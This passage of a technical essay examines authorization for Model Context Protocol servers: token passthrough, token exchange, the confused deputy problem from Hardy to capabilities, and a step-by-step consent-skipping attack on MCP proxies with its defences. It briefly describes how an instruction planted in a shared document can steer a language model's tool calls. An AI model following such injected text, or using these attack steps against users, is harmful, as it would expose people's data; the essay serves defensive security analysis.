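### The case against passthrough

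Model Context Protocol's security page gives several reasons for the ban, and they are not equally strong.

Passthrough lets clients bypass controls. Suppose the notes server shows agents only the notes folder, limits them to sixty searches a minute, and blocks deletions. If it forwards the agent's token to the storage service, that token works there too, so the agent, or a thief with a copy, can call the storage service directly and skip the notes server's rules. This is the best argument against passthrough, because careful programming in the notes server can't prevent the bypass. The argument is weak for a server that adds no rules and only translates messages, though the security page notes that such a server may need controls later.

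The accountability argument against passthrough is partly right. With passthrough, the storage service's log records the wrong program, and the notes server can't tell its clients apart if it can't read tokens from another issuer. But the storage log does record the right user. If the notes company instead used one powerful key for all its customers, which the rule against passthrough permits, the log would show the company but not Dana.

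The last argument is that if five services accept the same token, an attacker who controls one of them can use Dana's token at the other four. With a separate token for each service, the attacker gets only what the compromised service held.

A notes server that obeys the rule against token passthrough may still store a refresh token for every customer, as Drift did, and a break-in exposes them all. A server that only forwards tokens doesn't need to store any. An attacker who breaks in sees only the tokens of customers who connect while he has access, and each token expires within an hour or so. In this respect, passthrough can be safer for customers who rarely use the service.

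### The case for passthrough

The fullest defence of forwarding a user's token is *MCP's Identity Crisis* (2025), a blog post about company networks. Many firms have one central system that obtains tokens and hands them to internal services, which often can't reach an outside sign-in page. Scheduled jobs have no user present to sign in through a browser. Under MCP's rules, each server that calls another service must act as an OAuth client, with a callback address, token storage and refresh logic, although MCP servers were supposed to be easy to build. Forwarding the user's token avoids this work and lets the last service in the chain identify the user.

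*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) describes researchers who connected agents to Globus, a set of online services for research computing. They decided that managing tokens in hosted servers was too complicated, so they ran the servers on users' own machines instead.

The post defends "validated passthrough", not blind forwarding. The MCP server checks the token's issuer and expiry and confirms that its audience is the downstream service. The audience check would stop the transcription tool's operator, whose token has the wrong audience. According to the post, the large cloud companies' gateways work this way.

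The comparison with gateways is weaker than it looks because a company usually runs both the gateway and the service behind it, so the gateway is in effect part of the service named in the token. The notes company and the storage service are separate businesses. Validated passthrough also doesn't answer the first objection, since Dana's agent would hold a token that works directly at the storage service.

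The post's examples also don't show that the rule is unworkable. It cites the official Grafana, GitHub and Stripe servers, which receive a fixed credential when they start, as evidence that even large companies can't follow the guidance, but MCP recommends this setup for local servers. Among remote servers, Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 they tested acted as OAuth clients of another service. Those 119 were a selected group, but many developers have evidently managed to do this.

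The post also asks why people who trust an MCP server with their data shouldn't trust it with a token. One answer is that the server sees only the data its tools handle, while a token lets it make calls that nobody requested. That answer is incomplete, because the notes server also holds a storage token under the approved design and could abuse it. With the approved design, however, Dana has agreed to this access on the storage service's own page, and the storage service can identify the company it is dealing with and cancel only that company's access.

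### Exchanging the token

Token exchange resolves most of the practical complaints. The standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), describes how a service can trade the token it received for a new one that suits the next service. The exchange takes one request between two machines, with no browser or callback address.

Suppose one firm owns both the notes company and the storage service, and both trust the authorization server at `auth.notes.example`. At 09:10 Dana's agent searches her notes with the token it received at 09:00. The notes server checks the token and then sends this request, shown here without the encoding that web forms require:

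```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.notes.example
Authorization: Basic [the notes server's own identifier and secret]

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=[Dana's token]
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https://storage.example/files
&scope=files:read
```

The `subject_token` identifies the user for whom the notes server is requesting a token. The authorization server checks the notes server's secret and Dana's token. If its policy allows this combination, it issues a new token in one of two forms.

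| Claim | Token from Dana's agent | New token, delegation | New token, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `auth.notes.example` | `auth.notes.example` | `auth.notes.example` |
| `sub` | `user-4471` | `user-4471` | `user-4471` |
| `act` | none | `notes.example/mcp` | none |
| `aud` | `notes.example/mcp` | `storage.example/files` | `storage.example/files` |
| `scope` | `notes:read` | `files:read` | `files:read` |
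| `exp` | 10:00 | 09:11 | 09:11 |

In delegation, the token identifies Dana as the subject and uses the `act` claim (for "actor") to identify the notes server as the party acting for her. The storage service can log both and apply a rule such as "the notes server may read files for users but never delete them".

In impersonation, the notes server receives a token that identifies only Dana. Jones and colleagues explain that the storage service then can't distinguish the notes server from Dana within the rights the token covers. The log has the same gap as with passthrough, unless the authorization server also records the requesting client in a claim such as `azp` and the storage service checks it. The token's audience is correct, though, so it works only at the storage service, and the token from Dana's agent doesn't work there.

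Delegation is the better choice for an agent's tools, but the notes server can't require it. The server may attach an `actor_token` to identify itself, but the authorization server decides whether the issued token names both parties. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal, says that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent the actor across token types. A storage service that doesn't recognize the `act` claim may ignore it.

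Jones and colleagues let operators decide whether a program must authenticate before it exchanges a token, but they warn that without authentication, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for tokens at other services. This brings back the problem that separate audiences were meant to solve. The exchange also doesn't link the old token to the new one. If Dana cancels her agent's access thirty seconds later, the storage token normally keeps working until it expires, so the one-minute lifetime in the example limits how long it remains usable.

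The larger limit is that token exchange works only if the authorization server trusts the token's issuer, and Jones and colleagues leave open which issuers it should accept. In Dana's usual arrangement, the two companies are unrelated, so the storage service's authorization server has no reason to accept a token from the notes company. The notes company then has to send her through a second sign-in and usually store the resulting refresh token. Token exchange is therefore a good reply to the argument from company networks, where one sign-in system covers everything, but a weak one elsewhere.

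### Gateways, double audiences and unreadable tokens

Many companies put a gateway in front of their MCP servers so that an agent can reach its mail, notes and calendar tools at one address. A gateway that presents these tools as its own is an MCP server, so the agent's token has the gateway as its audience, and the gateway must obtain a new token for each server behind it. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) proposes exchanging the token from the user's company sign-in for these new tokens, which avoids a second consent page. That seems reasonable when an employer owns the data and sets the policy. It would be a poor way to connect Dana's private accounts, where the consent page is her only chance to refuse. The gateway also becomes an especially valuable target, because whoever controls it can request tokens for everything behind it.

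A gateway may instead only route traffic. Each server has its own address, such as `gateway.example/notes/mcp`, and its own token audience, and the gateway forwards each token, without reading it, to the server it was issued for. This arguably isn't passthrough, since no service accepts a token meant for another.

The full path must appear in the token, however. RFC 8707 allows an authorization server to replace the exact address with a more general one. If it writes only `gateway.example`, a token for the notes server also passes the check at the mail server. Campbell and colleagues raise the same concern about services that host several customers at one address, where one customer could use a token to reach another's data.

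A client may also request one token for several services by sending several `resource` parameters. The token's audience includes all of these services, so it passes each one's audience check, but each service can also use it at the others. The notes server could call the storage service as Dana's agent, and the storage service could read her notes. Every scope applies at every service, so if Dana wants her agent to read at both services but delete only at the storage service, a token with `read` and `delete` for both would also let it delete her notes.

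The audience check can't prevent this, so only the separate ban on forwarding restrains a notes server that holds such a token. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name a single resource per token. They show how a user like Dana can approve two services in one sign-in. The client then collects a token for the first service and uses the refresh token to get another for the second.

Some tokens are random strings that contain no readable information. The notes server then has to ask the authorization server about the token, a step called introspection, and the reply can include the audience. If a developer checks only that the reply marks the token as active, the notes server will also accept an active token meant for the transcription tool. If the reply contains no audience, or the token's issuer won't accept introspection requests from the notes server, the notes server can't establish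 that the token is meant for it and has to refuse the request.

### How common the two faults are

Only forwarding has a published estimate, and it is rough. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) used text patterns to search the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry. One group of patterns, meant to find code that puts a caller's credential into the `Authorization` header of an outgoing request, matched 98 servers, or 0.68%. Kraishan checked 42 of the matches by hand and judged 33 real, which lowers the estimate to 0.54%.

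The 0.54% is a minimum, and the true figure may be much higher. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of them contained a real problem, which was token passthrough in both cases. He treats this 1.7% miss rate as small, but 1.7% of the study's 248,817 files is about 4,100. Even 0.5%, the bottom of his confidence interval, would mean the scanner missed passthrough in more than 1,200 files, while it found passthrough in 98 servers. Several of the missed files could belong to one server, and two cases from a sample that may not be typical are weak evidence.

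The count is also weak evidence about commercial services, since Kraishan could read only public code, and half the servers he scanned had at most one star on GitHub. The patterns can't distinguish a caller's token for the MCP server from a key that the user supplied for the downstream service, although MCP's rules forbid a remote server to forward either.

Nobody appears to have measured how often MCP servers skip the audience check. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, says that developers still widely omit both the check and the `resource` parameter, but it gives no count. Zhou and colleagues tested for nine flaws, but a missing audience check was not among them. Researchers could test for this with their own accounts by requesting a token for another service from the authorization server that the MCP server uses, sending it to the MCP server, and seeing whether the server refuses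 it. The result would be meaningful only if the authorization server had named the other service in the token.

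## The confused deputy problem and the case for capabilities

A notes server can hold the right token for the right service and still use it on behalf of the wrong person. Operating system designers met this problem long before OAuth existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named it with what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977, set at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. By 1988 Hardy was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, was built around his solution.

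### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler from a system directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote to a file called `(SYSX)STAT`, where it collected statistics on which language features people used. To let it write to this file, the operators gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory.

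SYSX also contained `(SYSX)BILL`, the billing information. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the name of the debugging file. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because of the license, and debugging text replaced the billing records.

Hardy goes through four repairs:

| Repair | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The compiler refuses names in other directories | Customers had good reasons to send output to another directory |
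| The compiler refuses names in SYSX | The name SYSX didn't exist when the programmer wrote the output code, and somebody with rightful access to SYSX might want output there |
| The compiler refuses `(SYSX)BILL` | Other files in SYSX were sensitive too, and somebody would have to change the compiler for each new one |
| The compiler tells the operating system which of its two authorities it is using | Some programs soon needed more than two, and not all authority concerned files |

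Tymshare built the last of these as a new system call for "switching hats". The compiler could then open the statistics file under its license and the debugging file under the customer's own rights, so a request to write debugging output to the billing file would fail. This solved the compiler's problem, but Hardy reports that the designers saw no obvious way to generalize it, and the changes spread through the system.

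He also insists that the output code was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when the operators granted the license, and somebody would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file to notice.

### Three conditions

The attack on the billing file needed three things:

1. The deputy held authority from two sources. The customer lent the compiler his rights by running it, and the operators had given it the license.
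2. The request named an object without carrying any authority over it. Anyone can type `(SYSX)BILL`.
3. The system checked only whether the deputy could use the object. It did not check the rights of the person who supplied the name.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, offers a formal definition. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*) of an operation and a resource. A user U and a deputy D make a confused deputy when

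(*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(U) and (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(D),

U sends D a request, and D performs (*o*, *r*) as a result. This definition covers overwriting the billing file, but it also covers writing the harmless statistics. The customer couldn't write to `(SYSX)STAT`, but the compiler could, and it did so because the customer ran it. The definition therefore also needs to include who named the object, which Gallo later adds.

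Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, defines the confused deputy by who names the resource. In the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), he writes, "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This excludes the statistics file, whose name the compiler's author chose, but the definition is still too broad. In the thread *Permity* (Nicol, 2026), Karp describes a web server that reads the file behind a home page and shows it to a visitor who has no permission to open that file. This fits his definition, because the visitor named the page and the server used its own permission, but the server did exactly what the owner wanted. Mark Miller, in the same thread, calls the confused deputy one kind of excess authority, in which somebody can bring about more than anyone intended. The three conditions explain how the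 attack becomes possible, but whether it is an attack depends on what the owner intended.

### What it is not

The customer at Tymshare never saw or copied the license, so the defences against theft would not have helped. Gallo makes the same point about sender-constrained tokens, which prove that the right program is presenting the token but not that the token belongs to the request the program is working on.

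The attack escalated the customer's privileges without exploiting a bug of the usual kind, such as a buffer overflow that lets an intruder run his own code. The compiler worked as its author intended. Karp says he keeps meeting people who believe the deputy must have a bug, such as badly checked input, and who then design the wrong defence.

Excess privilege is harder to separate from the confused deputy, because the compiler needed access to one file but its license let it write to the whole directory. A license for `(SYSX)STAT` alone would have protected the billing records, but the customer could still have named `(SYSX)STAT` as his debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy reminds readers looking for a simpler solution that this file needs protection too. Karp goes further and says that least privilege, the rule of granting no more than a task requires, has nothing to do with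 the problem. That is too strong, since a narrower license limits the damage, but he is right that it doesn't prevent the attack.

### Access lists and capabilities

An access list is a record, kept with an object, of who may use it. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants access to it. The usual way to compare them is a table of rights, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1971. For Tymshare it would look like this:

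| | Customer's own file | `(SYSX)STAT` | `(SYSX)BILL` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler, under its license | none | write | write |

Each column of the table is an access list, and each row is the set of capabilities that one party holds. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, calls it a myth that the two systems are equivalent, a conclusion many people drew because both contain the same cells. The table shows who has which rights at one moment, but not how a program refers to an object or how rights change.

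An access-list system stores rights with the object, so a program needs a separate set of names to ask for it. The system then checks whether the program may have what it named. Miller and colleagues compare such ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it, to a door that opens by itself for the right person. With capabilities, a program has no name to offer separate from the right itself. Hardy summarizes the approach in a maxim, repeated by the software designers' blog Habitat Chronicles (2017): don't separate designation from authority.

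Rajani, Garg and Rezk confirmed the difference formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They defined a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks a program's rights when it writes to a location. Under capabilities, a program can't even obtain a reference to a location it may not write to. If a program that may write to *r*₁ but not to *r*₂ tries to store a reference to *r*₂ in *r*₁, access control allows this because the program writes only to *r*₁, but the capability rules prevent it. Rajani and colleagues proved that access control allows everything the capability rules allow, and more.

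With capabilities, the operators would give the compiler a reference to the statistics file when they installed it, and the customer would pass in a reference to his debugging file. The compiler would not handle file names. The customer couldn't pass a reference to the billing file because he wouldn't have one.

Ordinary Unix systems can come close to this. In the UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, which is a handle to an open file. If the launcher has only the customer's rights, it can't open the billing file. The system still uses access lists, but it now applies them to the customer.

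### Hardy's argument, premise by premise

Hardy tells a story and draws a lesson. Set out as an argument, it runs as follows:

1. Some programs must work for more than one party and hold authority from each.
2. In an access-list system, such a program asks for an object by name and can't indicate which authority it means to use.
3. One party can therefore name an object it has no right to, and the system will grant the request on another party's authority.
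4. The program can't prevent this by inspecting names, because a name doesn't show who is entitled to the object.
5. Letting the program choose among its authorities repairs particular cases but grows more complicated with every new party and kind of authority.
6. If the only way to designate an object is to hand over a capability for it, nobody can designate an object they have no access to.
7. Operating systems should therefore be built on capabilities.

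Hardy's description of access-list systems is accurate for the ones he knew, and his claim about designating by capability is true almost by definition. His claim that inspecting names can't work is too general, because whether inspection works depends on what the deputy knows. His claim that choosing among authorities grows unmanageable is an engineering judgement based on one company's experience.

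The conclusion also assumes that capabilities have acceptable overhead. Hardy's evidence is KeyKOS, his own company's product. He and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but their systems usually came out smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He also warned that adding capabilities to an existing system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both approaches. That warning matters for agents because nearly every service they use already runs on access lists.

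### Could a careful deputy check the requester's rights?

A deputy could check what the requester is allowed to do before it acts. Many web services do this. For example, a notes server can store Dana's export under her user number and refuse other customers access to it. The check is reliable in this case because the server itself records who owns each export.

In the compiler's case, the operating system kept the rules about files, which by Hardy's last count contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The compiler would have had to apply them on the customer's behalf each time it opened a file, and the answer could have changed between the check and the write. Karp adds that in many situations a deputy isn't allowed to know the requester's permissions, for example under HIPAA, the American law on health records.

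The deputy could instead act under the requester's identity and let the system check permissions. In an example from *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019), Alice calls Bob's service and names Carol's service in her request. If Bob signs in to Carol's service as Alice, the service correctly checks Alice's permissions, but Bob can now do everything there that Alice can. Bob may also need to use a permission that he has and Alice lacks, as the compiler does when it writes statistics.

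### Could access lists test both parties?

The system could also require that everyone involved in a request has the necessary right. Java and Microsoft's .NET do this through stack inspection. The stack is the chain of program parts waiting for one another to finish, and before a sensitive action the system checks that every part in the chain has permission. *Beyond stack inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) points out that code which has already finished is no longer on the stack, although it may have influenced what happens next. A part that returned a file name, for example, escapes the check. *Access Control Based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) closes this gap by taking into account all the code that has run. The drawback, according to Pistoia and colleagues, is that the system may then stop authorized code because something less trusted ran earlier.

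*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies a version of the idea to agents. It limits a deputy to the rights shared by everyone in the chain of delegation, and says that this rules out the problem by design. This works well for the notes server and Dana, because the rights they share are the rights to Dana's own files.

The rule works less well for the compiler. The customer could write to his own files and the compiler's license covered SYSX, so there was no file that both could write to. The rule would have protected the billing records, but it would also have blocked the statistics and the customer's ordinary debugging output. To write the statistics, the compiler would have to declare that it was using its own authority, which is the hat-switching call again. Testing all parties therefore suits programs that act only for their user,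 but works poorly for programs that also have tasks of their own.

Tyler Close argued in *ACLs Don't* (2009) that access lists can't decide correctly once more than two parties are involved, because each message drops information that the decision needs. Stack inspection can add the missing information, but only where one system can see the whole chain. In a message that van Kesteren (2009) quotes, Close notes that a web browser sees only which site each piece of code came from, so it can't tell apart several small programs running in the same page. The storage service has even less information, since it sees only the notes company.

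### Can anyone confine or revoke a capability?

Two old objections to capabilities are that nothing stops a holder from passing them on, and that nobody can take them back.

The best-known argument about passing on capabilities came from W. E. Boebert in 1984. In his example, Alice handles public documents, Bob handles secret ones, and the system must keep secrets out of public files. Alice has a capability to write to a public file. She stores the capability in that file, where Bob reads it and can then use it to copy secrets into the file. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if capabilities can be stored and read wherever data can. Nearly all capability systems keep the two apart, so Bob's right to read a file's data gives him no right to take capabilities from it. In these systems, a program can also pass a capability only to programs it already has a reference to. Bob therefore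 cannot get a capability if nobody who holds it has a reference to him.

The objection that capabilities can't be taken back is literally true, since a holder keeps the reference. But the owner can arrange for the reference to stop working, using a method D. D. Redell described in 1974. Suppose Dana wants to lend out her budget file for a week. She creates an object that forwards messages to the file, gives the borrower a reference to that forwarder, and keeps the ability to turn it off. When she turns it off, the borrower loses access, and so does everyone the borrower shared the reference with.

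Both replies work only if the system controls how capabilities move. Miller and colleagues accept that the objections hold for what they call "capabilities as keys", which people can copy and give to anyone.

### What capabilities don't prevent

In the thread *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system can't contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied that it is easy to build one by having the deputy put its capabilities in a table and let the client choose an entry. The notes server would make this mistake with its customers' storage tokens if a tool took a customer number as an argument and the server used it to pick the token. Anyone could then enter Dana's number and have the server use her token, however well each token is designed.

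Miller answered that a deputy is safe if clients can designate things to it only by handing over capabilities. He called this restriction so severe that many normal deputies won't meet it, though he expects most of them to be safe anyway. His rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it doesn't add its own authority to what a client gives it.

Rajani and colleagues proved a similar result. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the object, but not those in which the attacker does so implicitly. For instance, a deputy might hold references to two files of its own and choose which to change based on a number the attacker supplies, so the attacker decides which file changes without naming it. Capabilities would prevent every such attack only under restrictions that Rajani and colleagues say make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. They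 propose tracking where each value came from instead, which needs fewer restrictions.

The wider dispute over capabilities and access lists was never settled. In 2009, on a mailing list for web standards, Miller argued that capabilities are simply superior, since nobody disputed the weaknesses of access lists and researchers had refuted the supposed weaknesses of capabilities. Stachowiak (2009), of Apple, replied that this doesn't settle how to design a security system. A 2015 post on the Cryptography mailing list defends *Capability Myths Demolished* against a critic's complaint that the paper picks examples in which capabilities do well. Stachowiak's point seems right, because access lists make it easy for an administrator to see who can open a file, and the confused deputy is only one of the problems a designer has to weigh.

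### A web browser as the deputy

In cross-site request forgery, one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another. Suppose Dana is signed in to the notes company's website. Her browser holds a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies her, and attaches it to every request to that site. In another tab, she opens a page with a form that makes her browser send the notes company a request to delete all her notes. The browser attaches her cookie, so the company deletes them.

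All three conditions hold. The browser acts for Dana, using her cookies, and also for each site whose pages it displays. The hostile page names an address where it has no rights. The notes company checks only the cookie. The attacker never sees the cookie, so he hasn't stolen it.

*The Confused Deputy rides again!*, from Waterken, a project that builds capability software for the web, explains the usual defence in these terms. The notes company puts an unguessable secret in its own forms and refuses requests without it. The hostile page can't supply the secret, so naming the address is no longer enough to make a request succeed. Waterken recommends the same approach against clickjacking, in which an attacker lays an invisible copy of a real page over a game so that the player's clicks land on real buttons. If the page's address contains an unguessable secret, the attacker can't load the page.

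The drawback is that addresses end up in logs and browser histories, where people don't expect to find credentials. A leaked address that opens one page does less harm than a leaked token for a whole account.

### A vendor with many customers

*The confused deputy problem*, a documentation page from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a customer that hires a firm called Example Corp to monitor its cloud spending. Suppose the notes company is this customer. It creates a role, a set of permissions that another account can take on, and lets Example Corp's account use it. The notes company gives Example Corp the role's identifier, known as an ARN.

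Suppose one of Example Corp's customers learns the ARN of another customer's role and enters it in Example Corp's settings as his own. Example Corp then assumes the role and shows him the other customer's data, as AWS Community describes. Example Corp holds authority from many customers. The ARN only identifies the role and gives no right to use it, but AWS checks only whether Example Corp may use the role.

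The remedy is an external ID, a different one for each customer, which Example Corp sends whenever it takes on a role for that customer. The notes company sets its role to require the ID that Example Corp assigned to it. When the other customer enters the notes company's ARN, Example Corp sends that other customer's ID, and AWS refuses the request. External IDs must be unique but needn't be secret, according to the documentation of Panther, a security-monitoring vendor.

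An external ID is therefore a label AWS uses to identify which customer the vendor is working for, not a capability. It is much like Hardy's hat-switching call, with one hat per customer. This counts against his claim that the approach doesn't generalize, but its security still depends heavily on each deputy using it properly. The security company Praetorian found that 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented the ID correctly, as quoted in FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access*. AWS advises vendors to test whether they can assume a new customer's role without the correct ID and, if they can, not to store the role's ARN until the customer fixes the problem.

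Some of Amazon's own services check the rights of both parties instead. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) explains that the computing services EC2 and Lambda require the role to belong to the caller's own account and the caller to have permission to pass it to the service. This works because AWS has access to both parties' permissions, but the check can't control legitimate access between accounts.

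A capability could replace the external ID. The notes company would give Example Corp an unguessable credential instead of an ARN, and the other customer couldn't enter it because he wouldn't have it. But this would make theft more rewarding, because a thief who copied Example Corp's database could use every credential in it, as the thieves did with Drift's tokens. A stolen list of ARNs and external IDs is of little use to him, because AWS also checks that the caller is Example Corp.

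### Is a bearer token a capability?

Like a capability, the access token that Dana's agent sends to the notes server cannot be forged and works for whoever holds it. It differs from a capability in what it covers and how it is transmitted.

| | Access list | Dana's bearer token | Object capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the program select the authority it uses? | No | Yes, the MCP client sends the token | Yes |
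| Does naming an object also grant access to it? | No | No, the tool's arguments name the note | Yes |
| What does one grant usually cover? | One object, for one account | Every note the scope allows | One object |
| To whom can the holder pass it? | Nobody, unless the holder may edit the list | Anyone | Only programs it already has a reference to |

The token most resembles the "capabilities as keys" model described by Miller and colleagues, so the two old objections to capabilities apply to it. Its holder can copy it to anyone, and cancelling it may have no effect before it expires.

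Naming the object separately from the authority matters most for confused deputies. The token grants `notes:read`, and the tool's arguments specify which note, so whoever influences the arguments chooses which note the tool reads under the token's authority. The MCP client attaches the token to every call. Dana's rights are therefore ambient for the language model that writes the arguments, and they apply whether the request to read the salary notes came from her or from a paragraph in a shared document.

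Tokens can be closer to capabilities than this. In the 2026 thread with Miller, Karp mentions macaroons, tokens that list the permissions they delegate and identify the resource. Miller considers them more like capabilities than like access lists. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, proposes something similar for agents that call other agents. An agent would request a short-lived token for one task, such as reading the first quarter's reports, and refer to it in each call. In Semgrep's example, the call still contains the file's path as a separate argument, and the server checks the path against the token. That would stop an injected instruction from reaching other folders, but the agent could still be misled into opening the wrong file within the reports folder.

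A token that named a single note would still protect only the first hop, because the notes server holds storage tokens for all its customers. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) describes this as the remaining problem: capabilities deal with a single request, but in a longer chain a program may hold several unrelated authorities at once. Gallo proposes that each step carry a set of privileges *C*, and that the next step may keep or drop privileges but never add any:

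*C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ

If Dana's request starts with permission only to read her notes, no later step in that request can delete a file, even if the notes server's storage token allows deletion. Gallo assumes that every step comes with unforgeable evidence of the step that caused it, and leaves how to construct that evidence to other work. The notes company and the storage service also use different names for their permissions, so somebody must decide which files count as "notes". If that translation is too broad, Dana's files would be exposed, though Gallo treats this as a mistake in the policy rather than a failure of the model.

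## MCP proxies that skip the user's consent

The Model Context Protocol security page uses "confused deputy" for one specific attack on MCP proxies, which happens during sign-in, before anyone calls a tool. Dana clicks a link, and a stranger gets an access token to her notes without her being asked for permission. This works because the storage service remembers that she once approved the notes company.

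### One sign-in on top of another

So far, the notes company has had an authorization server with its own sign-in and consent page. Many operators build something simpler, an MCP server that acts as the authorization server for MCP clients but keeps no passwords. It sends the user's browser to the service behind it to sign in and, if that succeeds, issues its own token to the MCP client. Suppose the notes company does this too. It registered once, by hand, with the storage service, which identifies it as `notes-proxy` no matter which agent a customer uses.

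Operators choose this design largely because few existing sign-in services let unknown programs register. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorization servers (4%) supported dynamic registration. Dana's agent can't register at the storage service, so it registers at the notes server, which connects to the storage service in its own name.

### The attack on Dana

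The security page lists four conditions for the attack:

1. The proxy uses one fixed client identifier at the third-party service.
2. The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves, each with its own identifier and redirect URI.
3. The third-party service remembers a user's approval in a browser cookie and skips its consent page the next time.
4. The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each MCP client before sending her on to the third-party service.

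If the notes company meets all four, the attack goes like this:

1. In March, Dana connects her agent. The notes server sends her browser to the storage service, she approves `notes-proxy`, and the storage service records this in a cookie.
2. In May, an attacker registers a client at the notes server, with a redirect URI on his own website.
3. He prepares a sign-in link for this client, with a PKCE challenge made from his own verifier, and sends it to Dana.
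4. Dana clicks. The notes server redirects her browser to the storage service under the identifier `notes-proxy`.
5. The storage service finds the cookie, skips its consent page and sends an authorization code to the notes server.
6. The notes server exchanges this code for a storage token to Dana's files. It then issues a second authorization code, its own, for the attacker's client.
7. Dana's browser carries the second code to the attacker's website.
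8. He exchanges it for an access token and can now call the notes server's tools as Dana.

If Dana isn't signed in at the storage service in step 5, she sees its ordinary password page, and nothing on it reveals the attacker. The notes server keeps the storage token and uses it for each call the attacker makes, so he never holds it.

Every check along the way passes:

| Step | Authority in use | What the check confirms | What it leaves open |
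|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dana's approval from March | Dana approved the notes company | Which client the notes company is acting for |
| 6 | The notes company's identifier and secret | The notes company is exchanging the code | Whether Dana meant to start this sign-in |
| 7 | The notes server's power to issue codes | The redirect URI is the registered one | Whether Dana approved the person who registered it |
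| 8 | The code, which now represents Dana | The verifier matches the challenge | Nothing useful, since the attacker made both |

In step 5 the storage service checks the right user, but it can't tell that the wrong program is asking, because the only program the request identifies is `notes-proxy`. In the earlier attack through open registration, Dana at least saw a consent page and could refuse.

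### Removing one condition at a time

If the notes company had a separate identifier at the storage service for each MCP client, the storage service would have no approval on record for the attacker's client, so Dana would see a consent page at step 5. There would also be no shared identifier if the storage service offered MCP tools itself, because it would not need an intermediary.

If the notes server accepted only clients it already knew, the attacker would fail at step 2. Replacing dynamic registration with client ID metadata documents doesn't stop the attacker there, because a notes server that accepts documents from any domain will also accept the attacker's. The Model Context Protocol requires proxies to obtain the user's consent for each dynamically registered client. A proxy that accepts metadata documents from unknown clients needs to obtain consent for each of those clients too.

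If the storage service asked for consent every time, Dana would see a consent page at step 5. The page would name the notes company, which she trusts, so she might well press "Allow". Without the third condition, the attack would no longer be silent, but it could still succeed.

The fourth condition is the one the notes company can fix alone, and only the notes server has the attacker's client identifier and return address. According to GCVE's *FastMCP* (2026), a copy of an advisory on a case described below, skipping the consent page isn't by itself a fault in the third-party service. Many providers skip the page for clients that a user has already approved. That seems fair, since Dana would learn nothing about the attacker from being asked again about the notes company.

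### Is this a confused deputy?

This attack fits Gallo's formal definition of a confused deputy. The attacker has no right to read Dana's files, but the notes server does, and it reads them because of his request.

Karp's definition, in which the deputy uses its permission on something that another party designated, fits this attack less well. At Tymshare, the customer typed the name of the billing file. Here the attacker's link names only his own client and website, which he has every right to use. Dana's files are involved because her browser sends her cookie. In that respect the attack is closer to cross-site request forgery, with her browser as a second deputy.

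"Consent confusion" would be a more exact name than "confused deputy". Dana approved the notes company so that her agent could read her files, and two services together treated that approval as covering a stranger's program. The name would also suggest the repair, which is to record whom she approved. Someone who hears "confused deputy" may look for a missing check on tool calls, but by the time a tool is called, the attacker already holds a valid token that represents Dana.

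Vulnerability databases don't categorize these flaws consistently either. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) lists one under improper authentication, while Snyk's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy') Affecting fastmcp package* (2025) lists the same flaw under confused deputy. A developer who searches by category could miss one of these entries.

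### The defence, in order

The Model Context Protocol security page requires a proxy to get its own consent before it contacts the third-party service. For the notes server, that means:

1. Look up the client in a record of the clients this user has approved.
2. If it isn't there, show a consent page with the client's name, the storage permissions it would get and its redirect URI. Other sites must not be able to embed the page or forge its form.
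3. Compare the redirect URI in the request exactly with the registered one, so that the code can go only to the address on the page.
4. After Dana presses "Allow", generate a random `state` value, store it, tie it to her browser with a cookie, and only then redirect her to the storage service.
5. When she returns, check that the `state` in the reply matches the one tied to her browser. Refuse the reply if it doesn't, and delete the value after one use.

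The consent record has to list the specific clients Dana has approved. If it held only "Dana has consented", her approval of her own agent would also admit the attacker's client, and the original fault would occur at the notes server instead of the storage service.

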